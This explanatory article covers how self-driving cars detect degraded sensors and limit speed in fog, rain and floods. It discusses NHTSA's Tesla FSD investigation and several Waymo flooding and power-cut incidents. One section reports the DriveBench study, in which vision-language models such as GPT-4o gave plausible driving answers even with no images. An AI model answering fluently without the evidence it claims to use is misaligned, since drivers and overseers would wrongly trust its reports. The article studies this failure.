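Waymo's low crash rate doesn't settle the dispute either, because its cars also differ from Teslas in their maps, their remote staff and the places they drive. Nobody has published a comparison in which the same company trains one system with lidar and radar and another without, gives both as much data as a large fleet can collect, and drives them on the same roads in the same weather. Waymo could do much of this by retraining on its existing recordings with the lidar and radar data removed.

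The public evidence favours extra sensors if makers train the software to cope when one fails. It doesn't rule out a safe driverless car that uses only cameras, since such a car could slow down or stay parked in weather it can't handle. Tesla plans to mass-produce the Cybercab, which relies on cameras and has no steering wheel or pedals, according to CFi.CN's *Waymo警告特斯拉纯视觉不安全 自动驾驶多传感器更可靠* (2026). If Cybercabs and Waymos end up operating in the same cities, their crash rates in rain and fog, and how often each stays off the road, would allow a rough comparison.

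## Can the car tell when it can no longer see well enough?

A car can slow down or stay parked in bad weather only if its software detects that the sensors are failing. The software's list of detected objects is empty on a clear, empty road. It is also empty if fog hides a stationary van 60 metres ahead, so nothing in the list would make the planning software slow the car.

Software that detects degradation therefore has to check sensor data beyond the list of detected objects. Even on an empty road, a working lidar receives thousands of echoes from the asphalt, and a working camera records kerbs, lane lines and the texture of the surface. If these signals fade or disappear, the sensors are probably degraded.

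### Blocked covers and thick fog

Mud on a camera's lens stays in the same part of the image while the scene moves, so software can find it by comparing images taken as the car drives. A neural network can also learn what dirt looks like. In *SoilingNet* (2019), Michal Uřičář and colleagues trained one on images from dirty car cameras to recognize opaque dirt and transparent water, and reported high accuracy. It also helps to know where the dirt is, because a blob over the sky matters much less than one over the lane ahead.

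A blocked lidar typically loses all its distant echoes in one direction, including those from the road. Radar is harder to check because an empty road returns few echoes even when the radar is working. Slow changes are also easy to miss. At Cardington, the radar signal weakened for hours as water collected on the equipment. Software that compared each reading only with those from the previous few seconds would have found almost no change.

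For fog, software can estimate visibility from how quickly contrast fades with distance. Suppose the same lane line has a contrast C₁ at distance R₁ and C₂ at a greater distance R₂. The fog's extinction coefficient is then

σ = ln(C₁ / C₂) / (R₂ − R₁)

If the contrast is 0.40 at 10 metres and 0.12 at 30 metres, σ is about 0.06 per metre, which corresponds to a visibility of about 50 metres. The calculation assumes that the paint is equally fresh at both distances and the fog is even. It cannot detect a bank of dust that begins 100 metres further on.

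The car needs to determine whether it would detect a pedestrian at its stopping distance. This visibility measure is only a rough guide to that, because fog hides dark clothing from a lidar sooner than it hides traffic signs.

### Disagreement between sensors

The car can check its sensors against each other and notice, for example, when radar detects a vehicle 50 metres ahead but the camera doesn't. It can also check them against an HD map. If the map shows twelve poles and signs within range and the car detects only three, the sensors are probably degraded, although a lorry may be blocking the view.

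These comparisons fail when thick fog makes a camera and a lidar miss the same van, because both sensors then show the same empty road. A car with only cameras can compare overlapping views, which helps if one lens is dirty but much less if a low sun dazzles every forward-facing camera.

Software can also compare what it detects now with what it detected a moment ago. A van 40 metres ahead can't leave the road in a tenth of a second, so if the software stops detecting it and nothing has moved in front of it, the most likely explanation is a perception failure. This check can't help if the software never detected the van.

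### Uncertain models and unfamiliar images

Another approach is to estimate the uncertainty in the perception software's output. Engineers can train several copies of a network from different random starting points and compare their results, a method called an ensemble. If three of five copies detect a van and two don't, the software should treat that part of the road with caution.

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues tested ensembles and several rival methods on increasingly damaged images. Every method's confidence scores became less reliable as the damage increased, but the ensembles' scores remained the most reliable. Those networks had to name what an image showed. Detecting objects on a road adds a difficulty, because detectors usually give confidence scores only to objects they report. If all five copies miss a van, none of them gives it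 a score, so they show no disagreement about it.

Detectors of unfamiliar inputs avoid this problem by examining the whole image. A simple one compares each feature the network calculates, such as the amount of fine detail in the image, with that feature's average over the training images. It divides each difference by the feature's standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up. If three features are 3, 4 and 1 standard deviations from their averages, the total is 9 + 16 + 1 = 26. Ordinary images would average 3, and if the features were independent and normally distributed, only about one in 100,000 would reach 26.

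*OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark of such detectors, shows that they work better when new images differ more from the training set. One measure is how often a detector gives a randomly chosen unfamiliar image a higher score than a familiar one, which guessing would do 50% of the time. On a large collection of everyday photographs, the best methods achieved around 95% when the new images were very different from the training set, but only around 80% when they were similar. By this standard, dense fog is easier to detect than a thin haze that hides only distant pedestrians.

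But a carnival parade in bright sunshine may be perfectly visible even if it is unlike anything in the training data. And if engineers add thousands of foggy drives to that data, fog becomes familiar to the system, but a van behind it is no easier to detect. Training directly on labelled examples of degraded sensing, as Park and colleagues did with obscured camera images, avoids confusing unfamiliar images with poor ones.

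### Driving answers without a view of the road

Vision-language models can describe a scene in words, so in principle they could report that an image is too poor to use. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025), Shaoyuan Xie, Lingdong Kong and colleagues introduced DriveBench, a benchmark that tests how such models respond to bad images. They asked 12 models more than 20,000 questions about driving scenes, with clear images, images with one of 15 kinds of damage, or no images at all.

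The models often gave plausible answers even without a picture. The table shows average scores out of 100 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and for humans. "Perception" questions are about objects in the scene, "planning" questions are about what the car should do, and "behaviour" questions are about how the car itself is moving.

| | Clear images | Damaged images | No images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, perception | 35 | 35 | 36 |
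| GPT-4o, planning | 76 | 75 | 73 |
| GPT-4o, behaviour | 45 | 44 | 50 |
| People, perception | 48 | 38 | Not tested |
| People, behaviour | 70 | 54 | Not tested |

People did worse when the images were damaged, as expected if they were relying on them. GPT-4o's scores hardly changed, which suggests that it was using little information from the images. It could often guess the answer from general knowledge of driving and from the wording of the question, which might give an object's position. For example, "going ahead" is a good guess if a car is usually going straight.

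Xie and colleagues say the tests hid the problem through unbalanced questions and lenient scoring, and a benchmark that a model can pass without images is a poor test of vision. The models could sometimes identify the damage when asked about it directly, so some of the necessary information was available to them. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models are much more capable, but the experiment is worth repeating on any model a car will rely on. If a model gives the same answers when the images are removed, its fluent explanations are not evidence that the cameras are working.

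### Missed warnings and false alarms

Every method gives the software a score, and the software has to warn when that score is above a threshold. Suppose the score averages 0 in clear conditions and 3 in degraded ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both, and the software decides once a minute whether to warn.

| Threshold | Degraded minutes missed | False alarms per hour of clear driving |
|---|---|---|
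| 1 | 2% | About 10 |
| 2 | 16% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.08, or one every 12 hours |

No threshold is satisfactory here. A driver who gets ten false alarms an hour will soon ignore them, and a driverless car that responded to each one would keep slowing down or stopping for no reason. But a threshold that avoids nearly all false alarms misses half the real problems. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so reducing both requires a better score.

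Waiting for the score to stay high also reduces false alarms, for example from the shadow of a bridge, but it delays the warning. At 30 metres per second, a car travels 60 metres during a two-second wait. Uber's braking delay in Tempe involved the same trade-off.

Carmakers don't appear to publish how often their degradation detection misses a problem or raises a false alarm. NHTSA has asked Tesla for counts of both errors for two versions of its software, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker, along with each version's thresholds and the number of training examples showing fog, glare or dust. It also asked what Tesla did to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes caused the software to miss more real hazards.

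### The investigation of Tesla's FSD

The questions are part of investigation PE24031, which began on 17 October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a Tesla using FSD had entered an area where conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. In one, the car struck and killed a pedestrian. Another crash injured someone. The investigation covered about 2.4 million cars.

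NHTSA first asked whether FSD reacted appropriately to poor visibility. It later narrowed the alleged defect to FSD's failure to detect degraded camera visibility and warn the driver appropriately. The agency had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, when it closed this first stage of the investigation on 18 March 2026, according to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the crashes it reviewed, the agency says, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash.

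Tesla's answers to the agency also revealed additional crashes in similar conditions. In these, FSD either did not detect the degradation or did not warn the driver in time to react. It also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA doesn't make clear how many of these crashes are among the nine.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. On 27 June 2024, Tesla reported it under a federal order, and the next day it began developing an update to its degradation detection. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. Tesla did not say that the update would have prevented those three crashes, or that it may have affected the other six.

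NHTSA opened a more detailed stage, an engineering analysis numbered EA26002, on the day it closed the first. It covers 3,203,754 cars, including newer models, and six more recent incidents that may be related. NHTSA says the available data raise concerns about the updated system as well as the original. The agency did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Transport Topics reported that the new stage could provide the basis for a recall.

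The defect is still only alleged. Nine crashes among 3.2 million cars don't give a crash rate, because nobody has published how far the cars drove on FSD in fog, glare or dust. Human drivers crash in those conditions too. The agency believes Tesla may have under-reported such crashes, because Tesla said limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying them consistently.

In its letter of 2 July 2026, NHTSA made 24 requests. It asked Tesla to break down the time before a handover: when the obstruction first comes into view, when the software recognizes it, when the driver gets an alert and when FSD disengages. It also asked which conditions the software cannot recognize at all. The agency excluded poor visibility that the car can correct itself, as it may with wipers in ordinary rain or headlights in the dark.

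Request 4 concerns "Radar Saves Us", an internal document Tesla had submitted earlier in the investigation. The agency considers it particularly relevant to changes in degradation detection and to what Tesla understood about the limits of relying on cameras. It asked for the related emails, test records and safety assessments. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* argues that the document "almost certainly" contains Tesla's own evidence that radar detects things cameras miss. The document's contents are not public, so this is a guess based on the title, as the article more or less admits.

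Tesla had until 12 August to respond. On 5 August it asked for six more weeks to answer eight of the requests, and the next day the agency extended the deadline for those eight to 23 September, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). The eight include those about "Radar Saves Us", the details of each crash, the list of driver alerts and the reduction of false alarms. As of 5 December 2026, there was no public report that the agency had found a defect, closed the case or obtained a recall.

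### Tesla's position

According to NHTSA, Tesla said in an April 2025 earnings call that it had developed a breakthrough in "direct photon-counting" that eliminates the degradation its cameras suffer from glare. A camera normally turns its raw pixel readings into a picture that looks good to people, which can discard small differences in very bright or dark areas. Tesla instead gives the raw readings to its neural network.

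Photon counting could plausibly help with glare as long as the pixels aren't saturated. It is less likely to help in fog, which removes contrast before the light reaches the camera. NHTSA has asked for a technical description, test results and a list of the cars that have the feature. The agency asks about photon counting and Vision Failsafe Ranker separately, so it is unclear how photon counting relates to the update that may have affected three crashes.

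Musk has defended removing radar by arguing that it adds noise. In messages that Electrek published, he agreed that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said no such radar existed when Tesla made the decision. Tesla's fuller response to the investigation is hard to assess, partly because its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) covers material from a November 2024 meeting with the agency.

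Tesla's manuals tell drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and stay attentive whenever they use FSD, but some of its publicity gives a different impression. NHTSA's July letter lists 15 examples, including Tesla's statement that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Another is Musk's statement that it "can operate in all conditions", written in reply to a post saying that FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight. The agency asked whether each example is accurate and whether it implies that the system can do more than it can.

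### Why a late warning fails

A supervising driver needs time to notice a warning, understand the situation and act. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (2019), by Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues, combined 129 studies of drivers taking control from automation. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds. Drivers took longer when holding a phone or looking away from the road.

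Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second towards a stationary vehicle, and the driver can brake at 7 metres per second squared. Braking to a stop takes about 64 metres.

| Driver | Distance covered before braking | Total distance to stop | Warning needed before impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacts in 0.84 s, like Google's test drivers | 25 m | 89 m | 3.0 s |
| Reacts in 2.7 s | 81 m | 145 m | 4.8 s |

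An alert one second before impact leaves even the faster driver about 5 metres in which to brake. A useful warning has to come while the road ahead still seems empty, because degraded sensors may never detect the vehicle the car is about to hit. The software therefore has to warn about the poor visibility itself, which makes false alarms hard to avoid.

Natasha Merat and colleagues found in a 2014 simulator study that drivers needed up to about 40 seconds after taking the wheel to steer steadily again. In *"Take over!"* (2013), Christian Gold and colleagues compared warnings given 5 and 7 seconds before a hazard. Drivers with less time reacted sooner but made worse decisions, checking their mirrors less and braking hard more often. Most takeover studies use simulators, and many let participants do something else until the alert, so they may exaggerate the delay for an FSD driver who is watching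 the road as the manual requires.

In the studies that Zhang and de Winter's team combined, drivers also took over faster after a sound or vibration than after a purely visual alert. According to NHTSA, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. The agency has asked Tesla for its reasons and any safety tests. Tesla may have wanted to make false alarms less annoying. A silent yellow message is probably easier to miss, though nobody has shown that the change contributed to a crash.

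Attentive drivers can also fail to intervene. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Trent Victor and colleagues asked 76 people to supervise a highly reliable car on a test track. After about half an hour, an obstacle (another car or a bag) appeared in the lane, and the car did not avoid it. Twenty-one drivers (28%) hit the obstacle even though they were looking at it. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had told them about the system's limits. Many seem to have expected the car to avoid the obstacle.

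NHTSA has raised concerns about such overreliance elsewhere in its work on FSD. In a 2025 message, Tanya Topka, who directs its defects office, questioned a Tesla feature that appeared to recommend FSD to drowsy drivers, who are less able to respond to a warning. In a separate investigation, NHTSA is examining unexpected behaviour by FSD, such as changing into an oncoming lane, and whether drivers had any warning or enough time to intervene.

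In fog, the driver may not be able to see the vehicle ahead either. Someone already driving can slow down as the fog thickens, but someone who takes over at the last moment starts at whatever speed the software chose. A driverless car has no driver to warn, so its software must respond to the loss of visibility on its own.

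## How does poor sensing limit where and how fast a car can safely drive?

A driverless car can respond to poor sensing by slowing down, taking another route or not driving at all. How much it has to slow down depends on how far ahead it can detect an obstacle, how quickly it reacts and how hard it can brake.

### Stopping within the detected distance

Suppose a car travelling at speed v detects a stationary van at a distance d. If its reaction time is t, it covers v·t before the brakes start to work. It then slows at a steady deceleration a. This takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the car covers another v²/(2a). It stops in time only if

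v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ d

Solving for v gives the highest safe speed:

v = a (√(t² + 2d/a) − t)

Half a second is a reasonable reaction time for software, and 4 metres per second squared is a cautious braking rate for a wet road. With those values, a car with a detection range of 50 metres can safely drive at up to 18.1 metres per second, or about 65 km/h. It covers 9 metres while reacting and 41 while braking. With a range of 20 metres, the highest safe speed is about 39 km/h. The table shows the highest safe speed for other combinations.

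| Conditions | 20 m range | 50 m range | 100 m range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road (7 m/s²), 0.5 s reaction | 49 km/h | 83 km/h | 123 km/h |
| Wet road (4 m/s²), 0.5 s reaction | 39 km/h | 65 km/h | 95 km/h |
| Wet road (4 m/s²), 1.5 s reaction | 29 km/h | 54 km/h | 82 km/h |
| Packed snow (2 m/s²), 0.5 s reaction | 29 km/h | 47 km/h | 68 km/h |
| Ice (1 m/s²), 0.5 s reaction | 21 km/h | 34 km/h | 49 km/h |

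A car's safe speed depends on how far away it can detect the hardest-to-see object it might meet, and that distance can be much shorter than the visibility. In fog with 50 metres of visibility, a typical lidar can detect a dark surface only out to about 32 metres, which lowers the safe speed on a wet road from 65 km/h to 51 km/h.

Late detection can greatly increase the speed of a collision because a braking car loses most of its speed near the end of its braking distance. If a car travelling at 65 km/h on a wet road detects the van at 35 metres instead of 50, it hits the van at about 39 km/h. Poor grip has a similar effect. On packed snow, a car travelling at 65 km/h hits the van at about 46 km/h even if it detects the van at 50 metres.

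At high speed, steering around an obstacle takes less distance than stopping. At 30 metres per second on a wet road, a car needs about 128 metres to stop but only about 57 to react and move two metres sideways. However, the car can swerve safely only if its sensors can confirm that the next lane is empty, and fog that hides the obstacle may also hide something in that lane.

The formula also assumes that the obstacle is stationary. On a lane too narrow for two cars to pass, an oncoming driver needs room to stop too. If both cars brake equally well, each can use only half of the 50 metres, and the limit on a wet road drops from 65 km/h to 44 km/h.

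### Human drivers in fog

A surprised human driver takes roughly 1.5 seconds to start braking, so with 50 metres of visibility on a wet road, the highest speed at which they can stop within the distance they can see is about 54 km/h. German traffic law sets a similar limit of 50 km/h when fog, snow or rain cuts visibility below 50 metres.

Many people drive too fast to stop safely. In October 2023, fog mixed with smoke from marsh fires covered Interstate 55 in Louisiana, and about 158 vehicles crashed in a pile-up.

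Researchers have disagreed about how fog affects drivers' speed. In a 1998 simulator experiment published in *Nature*, Robert Snowden and colleagues found that people drove faster as the image became foggier, apparently because low contrast made their own speed seem lower. In *Foggy perception slows us down* (2012), Paolo Pretto and colleagues objected that the earlier experiment had reduced contrast equally at all distances, while real fog hides distant things more than near ones. When they simulated fog that thickened with distance, people slowed from about 85 km/h to about 71 km/h. So drivers probably slow down in fog, but often by too little.

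Software that applies the stopping formula consistently would therefore have an advantage over people in fog, but it would still share the road with human drivers. Suppose visibility is 50 metres and a robotaxi on a wet motorway has slowed to 39 km/h because dirt has cut its detection range to 20 metres. A driver approaching from behind at 100 km/h, with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, needs about 61 metres to slow to the robotaxi's speed but can see only 50 metres ahead. Rear fog lights help because they are visible from further away than the car itself. Even so, a car that slows enough to stop for obstacles ahead can be at risk of being hit from behind, and it may be better to leave the motorway before the fog thickens.

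### What the UN rules require

UN Regulation 157 legally ties speed to sensor range for automated lane-keeping systems, a Level 3 technology for motorways. The European Union, Japan and many other countries apply it, but the United States doesn't. The regulation allows these systems only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.

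The original version of UN Regulation No. 157, which took effect in 2021, limited automated lane-keeping systems to 60 km/h and required them to detect vehicles up to at least 46 metres ahead. An amendment that took effect in 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h for cars whose sensors have enough range.

| Maximum speed | Minimum forward detection range |
|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 46 m |
| 80 km/h | 60 m |
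| 100 km/h | 90 m |
| 120 km/h | 130 m |
| 130 km/h | 150 m |

Above 60 km/h, these ranges closely match the stopping distances for a reaction time of half a second and braking of 5 metres per second squared. That braking rate is a little optimistic for a wet road. At the 4 metres per second squared used earlier, a car with a sensing range of exactly 150 metres should drive no faster than about 118 km/h.

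The regulation accepts that no system will achieve its full sensing range in all conditions. It requires the car to detect conditions that shorten the range and compensate, for example by slowing down or handing control back to the driver. If the driver doesn't respond, the car normally waits at least ten seconds before it begins to stop. The rule's effectiveness depends on how well the car detects these conditions, because a system that overestimates its range will choose too high a speed.

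A broader UN regulation would cover automated driving systems in general, including robotaxis. A UN working group endorsed a draft in January 2026 and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, which had a vote scheduled for June. UN vehicle regulations usually take at least six months to come into force after a vote, so the rules could not apply before about the start of 2027. The draft relies less on fixed numbers and more on a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe within its ODD. Companies would also have to submit to audits and tests and report on how their cars perform in service. This approach suits robotaxis better than a single table could, because city driving involves many more kinds of hazard than motorway driving, but it requires more judgment from assessors.

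### Keeping a fleet inside its limits

California requires a company applying to deploy driverless cars to list the conditions in which they can't operate reliably, such as snow, fog, black ice or wet roads. The company must also certify that the cars can't drive themselves outside their operational design domain (ODD). A geographical boundary is easy to enforce because the software can exclude routes that cross it. Weather limits are harder to enforce because weather can change during a trip and differ from one street to the next.

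A company can enforce a weather limit at several points:

- Before a storm, it can use forecasts to reduce the number of cars on the road or cancel service.
- During a trip, it can send the cars updated maps that close flood-prone streets, and the cars can slow down or take another route.
- When a car reaches conditions it can't handle, it can pull over or stop.

Each Waymo car also measures the weather and shares the data with the other cars in the city, according to Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025). The shared data can reveal a local downpour that a distant rain gauge misses, but only after at least one car has driven into it.

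Pausing service doesn't clear the roads at once either. If an underpass can flood in ten minutes and the average trip takes twenty, many cars will still be driving when the water arrives. A fleet has to stop taking passengers before conditions become dangerous, or its cars need to recognize the danger on their own. One of these safeguards failed for Waymo during floods in 2026.

### A flooded road in San Antonio

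On 20 April 2026, San Antonio's airport recorded 4.42 inches (112 millimetres) of rain, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*. An empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed down without stopping. The flood carried it into Salado Creek, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). Government Technology reports that retrieving the car took most of a day.

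The sensors detected the water early enough for the car to slow down before reaching it. At 40 mph on a wet road, a car with half a second of reaction time needs about 49 metres to stop. The fault was in how the car responded to the water, and Waymo told NHTSA that the same thing could happen on other "higher speed roadways". Waymo left the space for the cause blank in the recall report. The restriction to faster roads suggests that the software took into account the danger of stopping in fast traffic, but that is a guess.

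Water depth is also hard to judge. Muddy water hides the road from cameras and lidar, which may not even detect the water's surface. A car with an HD map could estimate the depth from the mapped height of the road at the water's edge. If the road there is 40 centimetres higher than at its lowest point, the water at the lowest point is about 40 centimetres deep. This works only if the water is roughly level and hasn't washed away the road.

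The US National Weather Service warns that 12 inches (30 centimetres) of moving water can carry away most small cars. Heavier cars can float too. A 2.2-tonne car whose underside covers 8 square metres displaces 0.8 tonnes of water for every 10 centimetres that the water rises above its floor. Unless water gets in, the car starts to float when the water is about 28 centimetres above the floor, and its tyres lose grip before that.

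Waymo already knew about the hazard, so it was a known hazardous scenario in the terms of ISO 21448. Earlier in April, another empty Waymo had become stranded in floodwater in San Antonio. In Phoenix, some had got stuck with passengers inside, including during a storm the previous September, though nobody was hurt.

On the day of the accident, Waymo began using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. Its safety board decided on a recall four days later. Recall 26E026 covered all 3,791 vehicles in the fleet that could drive without a human. All had received the interim limits by 20 April, but they still had the software that might drive them into a flood. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) shows that Waymo was still developing the final remedy in May, and the agency required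 it to file an amended report describing that remedy.

Waymo's interim fix reduced the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the car is allowed to drive, but didn't make the car any better at driving within it. This was a sensible emergency measure because Waymo could apply it in hours, but it relied on someone predicting where the floods would be.

### Atlanta and San Francisco

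The prediction failed on 20 May, when more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during afternoon rush hour. An empty Waymo got stuck on a flooded road before the National Weather Service had issued any flood alert, according to Claims Journal (2026). Waymo told AJC (2026), the website of Atlanta's main newspaper, that such alerts are only one of its inputs. None of its other triggers had taken effect either, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*.

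One of the newspaper's videographers was riding in another Waymo that afternoon. The car got stuck three times, and a trip that normally takes 20 minutes took two and a half hours. Waymo said that only one car in the city needed recovering and that the storm had "temporarily waylaid" a handful of others.

Waymo paused service in Atlanta, Nashville, San Antonio, Houston, Dallas and Austin, according to the Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents*. Atlanta's service resumed after a week, AJC reported. In San Antonio, Texas Public Radio had expected rides to return in mid-May, but passengers couldn't use the service again until mid-September, according to Karlis (2026) in *Waymo resumes picking up San Antonio customers*.

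By then Waymo had updated its software to better detect floodwater and route around it, and had made its weather alerts respond faster, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026). It is unclear whether these updates are the final remedy that NHTSA asked for.

The next big test was a storm in San Francisco on 18 November. Waymo had tracked it in advance and reduced its fleet, according to *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (2026) in The Machine Record, a register of robot incidents that draws on press reports. At about 10:20 a.m., a Waymo on Oak Street came to water that was spouting from manholes and had flooded two lanes. It stopped in one of the few lanes that other drivers could still use (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*). Several Waymos apparently stalled on the street that morning.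 Another was out of action at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street.

A passenger crossing the city at the same time said his car had pulled over at least ten times in an hour and a half, and that he could no longer reach Waymo's support staff. The company paused its Bay Area service from about 11 a.m. until the end of the day.

The Oak Street car made the opposite mistake to the San Antonio car. It stayed out of the water but stopped where other drivers could still get through. Moving the threshold for stopping reduces one error but increases the other, as with warnings about degraded sensors. A better estimate of water depth would reduce both.

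People also misjudged the same storm, and San Francisco firefighters rescued two of them from cars stranded in floodwater at about 10:35 that morning. The National Weather Service says that more than half of US flood drownings happen when somebody drives into dangerous water. Unlike ordinary drivers, a company can take a whole fleet off the road in advance, as Waymo did at 4 a.m. on 23 November, ahead of more storms and the year's highest tides. City officials had asked people to avoid nonessential travel, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026).

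Pausing robotaxi service early inconveniences riders little when city officials want everyone at home. It is more disruptive where heavy rain is routine, and a city that relied on robotaxis would lose part of its transport whenever the forecast was bad.

### Why stopping is not always safe

A Level 4 car's minimal risk condition is usually a stop, but the flooded streets show that the risk of stopping depends on where the car is. FOX 5 reported that the Atlanta car stopped completely when it encountered the water and then got stuck there. During a flash flood, a car that stops at the bottom of a dip may be in deeper water a few minutes later, so it would be safer to turn around and stop on higher ground.

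A self-driving car that stops on a fast road risks being hit from behind. A driver doing 100 km/h on a wet road needs about 138 metres to stop, assuming 1.5 seconds to react, so in fog with 50 metres of visibility they will probably hit a stationary car. If there is a hard shoulder and the car can reach it, stopping there is safer than stopping in a traffic lane.

A stopped car can also harm people elsewhere, for example by delaying an ambulance. One stalled car rarely does much damage, but a condition that stops one Waymo is likely to stop many others at the same time, because they all run the same software.

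On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Many Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service that evening. The cars' sensors were working normally. Waymo later said that its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but that cars sometimes send a request for a remote worker to confirm the situation before proceeding. The fleet drove through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to the company, but so many cars sent requests at once that some waited a long time for an answer.

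Workers who answer requests from self-driving cars can quickly fall behind. Suppose 20 workers serve a fleet of 1,000 cars, and each request takes one minute to answer. If each car normally drives for two hours between requests, about eight workers are busy at any time. If a power cut makes each car ask after every ten minutes of driving, the workers can answer only 20 requests a minute, which is enough to keep 200 cars moving. The other 800 are stopped, nearly all of them waiting for someone to answer.

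Reducing the number of requests is more practical than hiring more remote staff, because the company would need five times as many people for an event that happens a few times a year. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could treat dark signals more decisively. This would make the cars less cautious in order to keep them moving, which is reasonable only if they rarely misjudge a dark junction. The 7,000 crossings are encouraging evidence, though a human approved some of them.

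### What Waymo's crash record covers

Despite these failures, Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers in the places where they operate. In the most detailed published analysis, a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human benchmarks for the same cities. They counted crashes regardless of fault and sorted them into 11 types. The largest reduction Waymo highlights is at intersections, where its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes.

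Figures up to June 2026 cover nearly five times the distance, and the reductions have held up.

| Injury crashes involving | 56.7 million miles | Over 270 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 92% fewer | 93% fewer |
| Cyclists | 82% fewer | 86% fewer |
| Motorcyclists | 82% fewer | 82% fewer |

Waymo calculates that the 82% reduction in all injury crashes over the longer distance amounts to 841 fewer crashes, which implies about 185, compared with roughly 1,025 for human drivers. The 95% reduction in crashes with serious injuries or deaths amounts to 55 fewer, which implies about three, compared with 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, though even 85% would be a large improvement.

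The company did the analysis itself, but a 2024 study with the reinsurer Swiss Re offers some outside support. It used insurance claims instead of crash reports and found 92% fewer bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

The record is therefore strong evidence that a car with good sensors, a detailed map and a company that can call it off the road is safer than the average driver on the same streets. It can't show how the same car would perform in a San Antonio flood or on an unmapped country road, because Waymo tries to keep its cars out of both.

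The record may also make Waymo look slightly safer than it is, because the human benchmarks include crashes in storms that Waymo's cars didn't drive in. This can't explain much of the difference. If 2% of human driving took place in such storms, with twice the usual crash rate, leaving it out would lower the human benchmark by about 2%, and Waymo's reduction would still be about 82%.

Waymo's crash total could still conceal a weakness in bad weather, just as it could conceal one around freeway construction. The human benchmark is about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. If 1% of Waymo's miles were in dense fog or very heavy rain, and its cars crashed at three times that rate there, they would have had about 31 injury crashes in those conditions. Those crashes would already be included in the total of 185, so the overall reduction would still be 82%. Crash rates broken down by rainfall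 and visibility would show whether such a weakness exists, but Waymo's headline figures combine all weather.

The locations also matter. Waymo gives the distance for each city up to June 2026.

| Area | Driverless miles |
|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million |
| Austin | 21.1 million |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million |

Nearly 60% of the driving was in Phoenix and Los Angeles, where it seldom rains. San Francisco often has fog and winter rain, so the record probably includes many ordinary foggy and wet trips. None of the five areas regularly gets snow on its city streets.

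### Driving in winter

Falling snow shortens the distance at which a car can detect obstacles, and snow on the road lengthens the distance it needs to stop. A car on packed snow needs about 55 metres to stop from 50 km/h, even if its sensors reach hundreds of metres in clear air. It therefore has to estimate how slippery the road is as well as how far it can detect obstacles.

A car can measure the road's grip by how much its wheels slip, turning slightly faster than the car is moving when it accelerates or slightly slower when it brakes. But this measures only the road already under the car. To slow down before an icy bend, the software has to recognize ice from a distance. Waymo says its AI can distinguish snow, slush, ice and normal road, and that its cars adjust their speed, acceleration and braking when they detect low traction. Heating elements and an automatic cleaning system keep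 the sensors clear.

By October 2025, Waymo had driven "tens of thousands of miles" in snow, in places such as upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. It also practises losing traction on ice at closed test sites and simulates rare storms. Tens of thousands of miles is enough to find common problems but not to measure safety. At the benchmark rate for the five snow-free areas, human drivers would have about 0.2 injury crashes in 50,000 miles, so driving that far without one would show almost nothing about injury risk.

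Waymo plans to set rules for when its cars operate in each city, based on local conditions. The stricter those rules are, the less useful the service will be in winter. A company could achieve an excellent crash rate in a snowy city by parking its cars whenever it snows, so the crash rate is hard to interpret without knowing the share of winter hours the cars were running.

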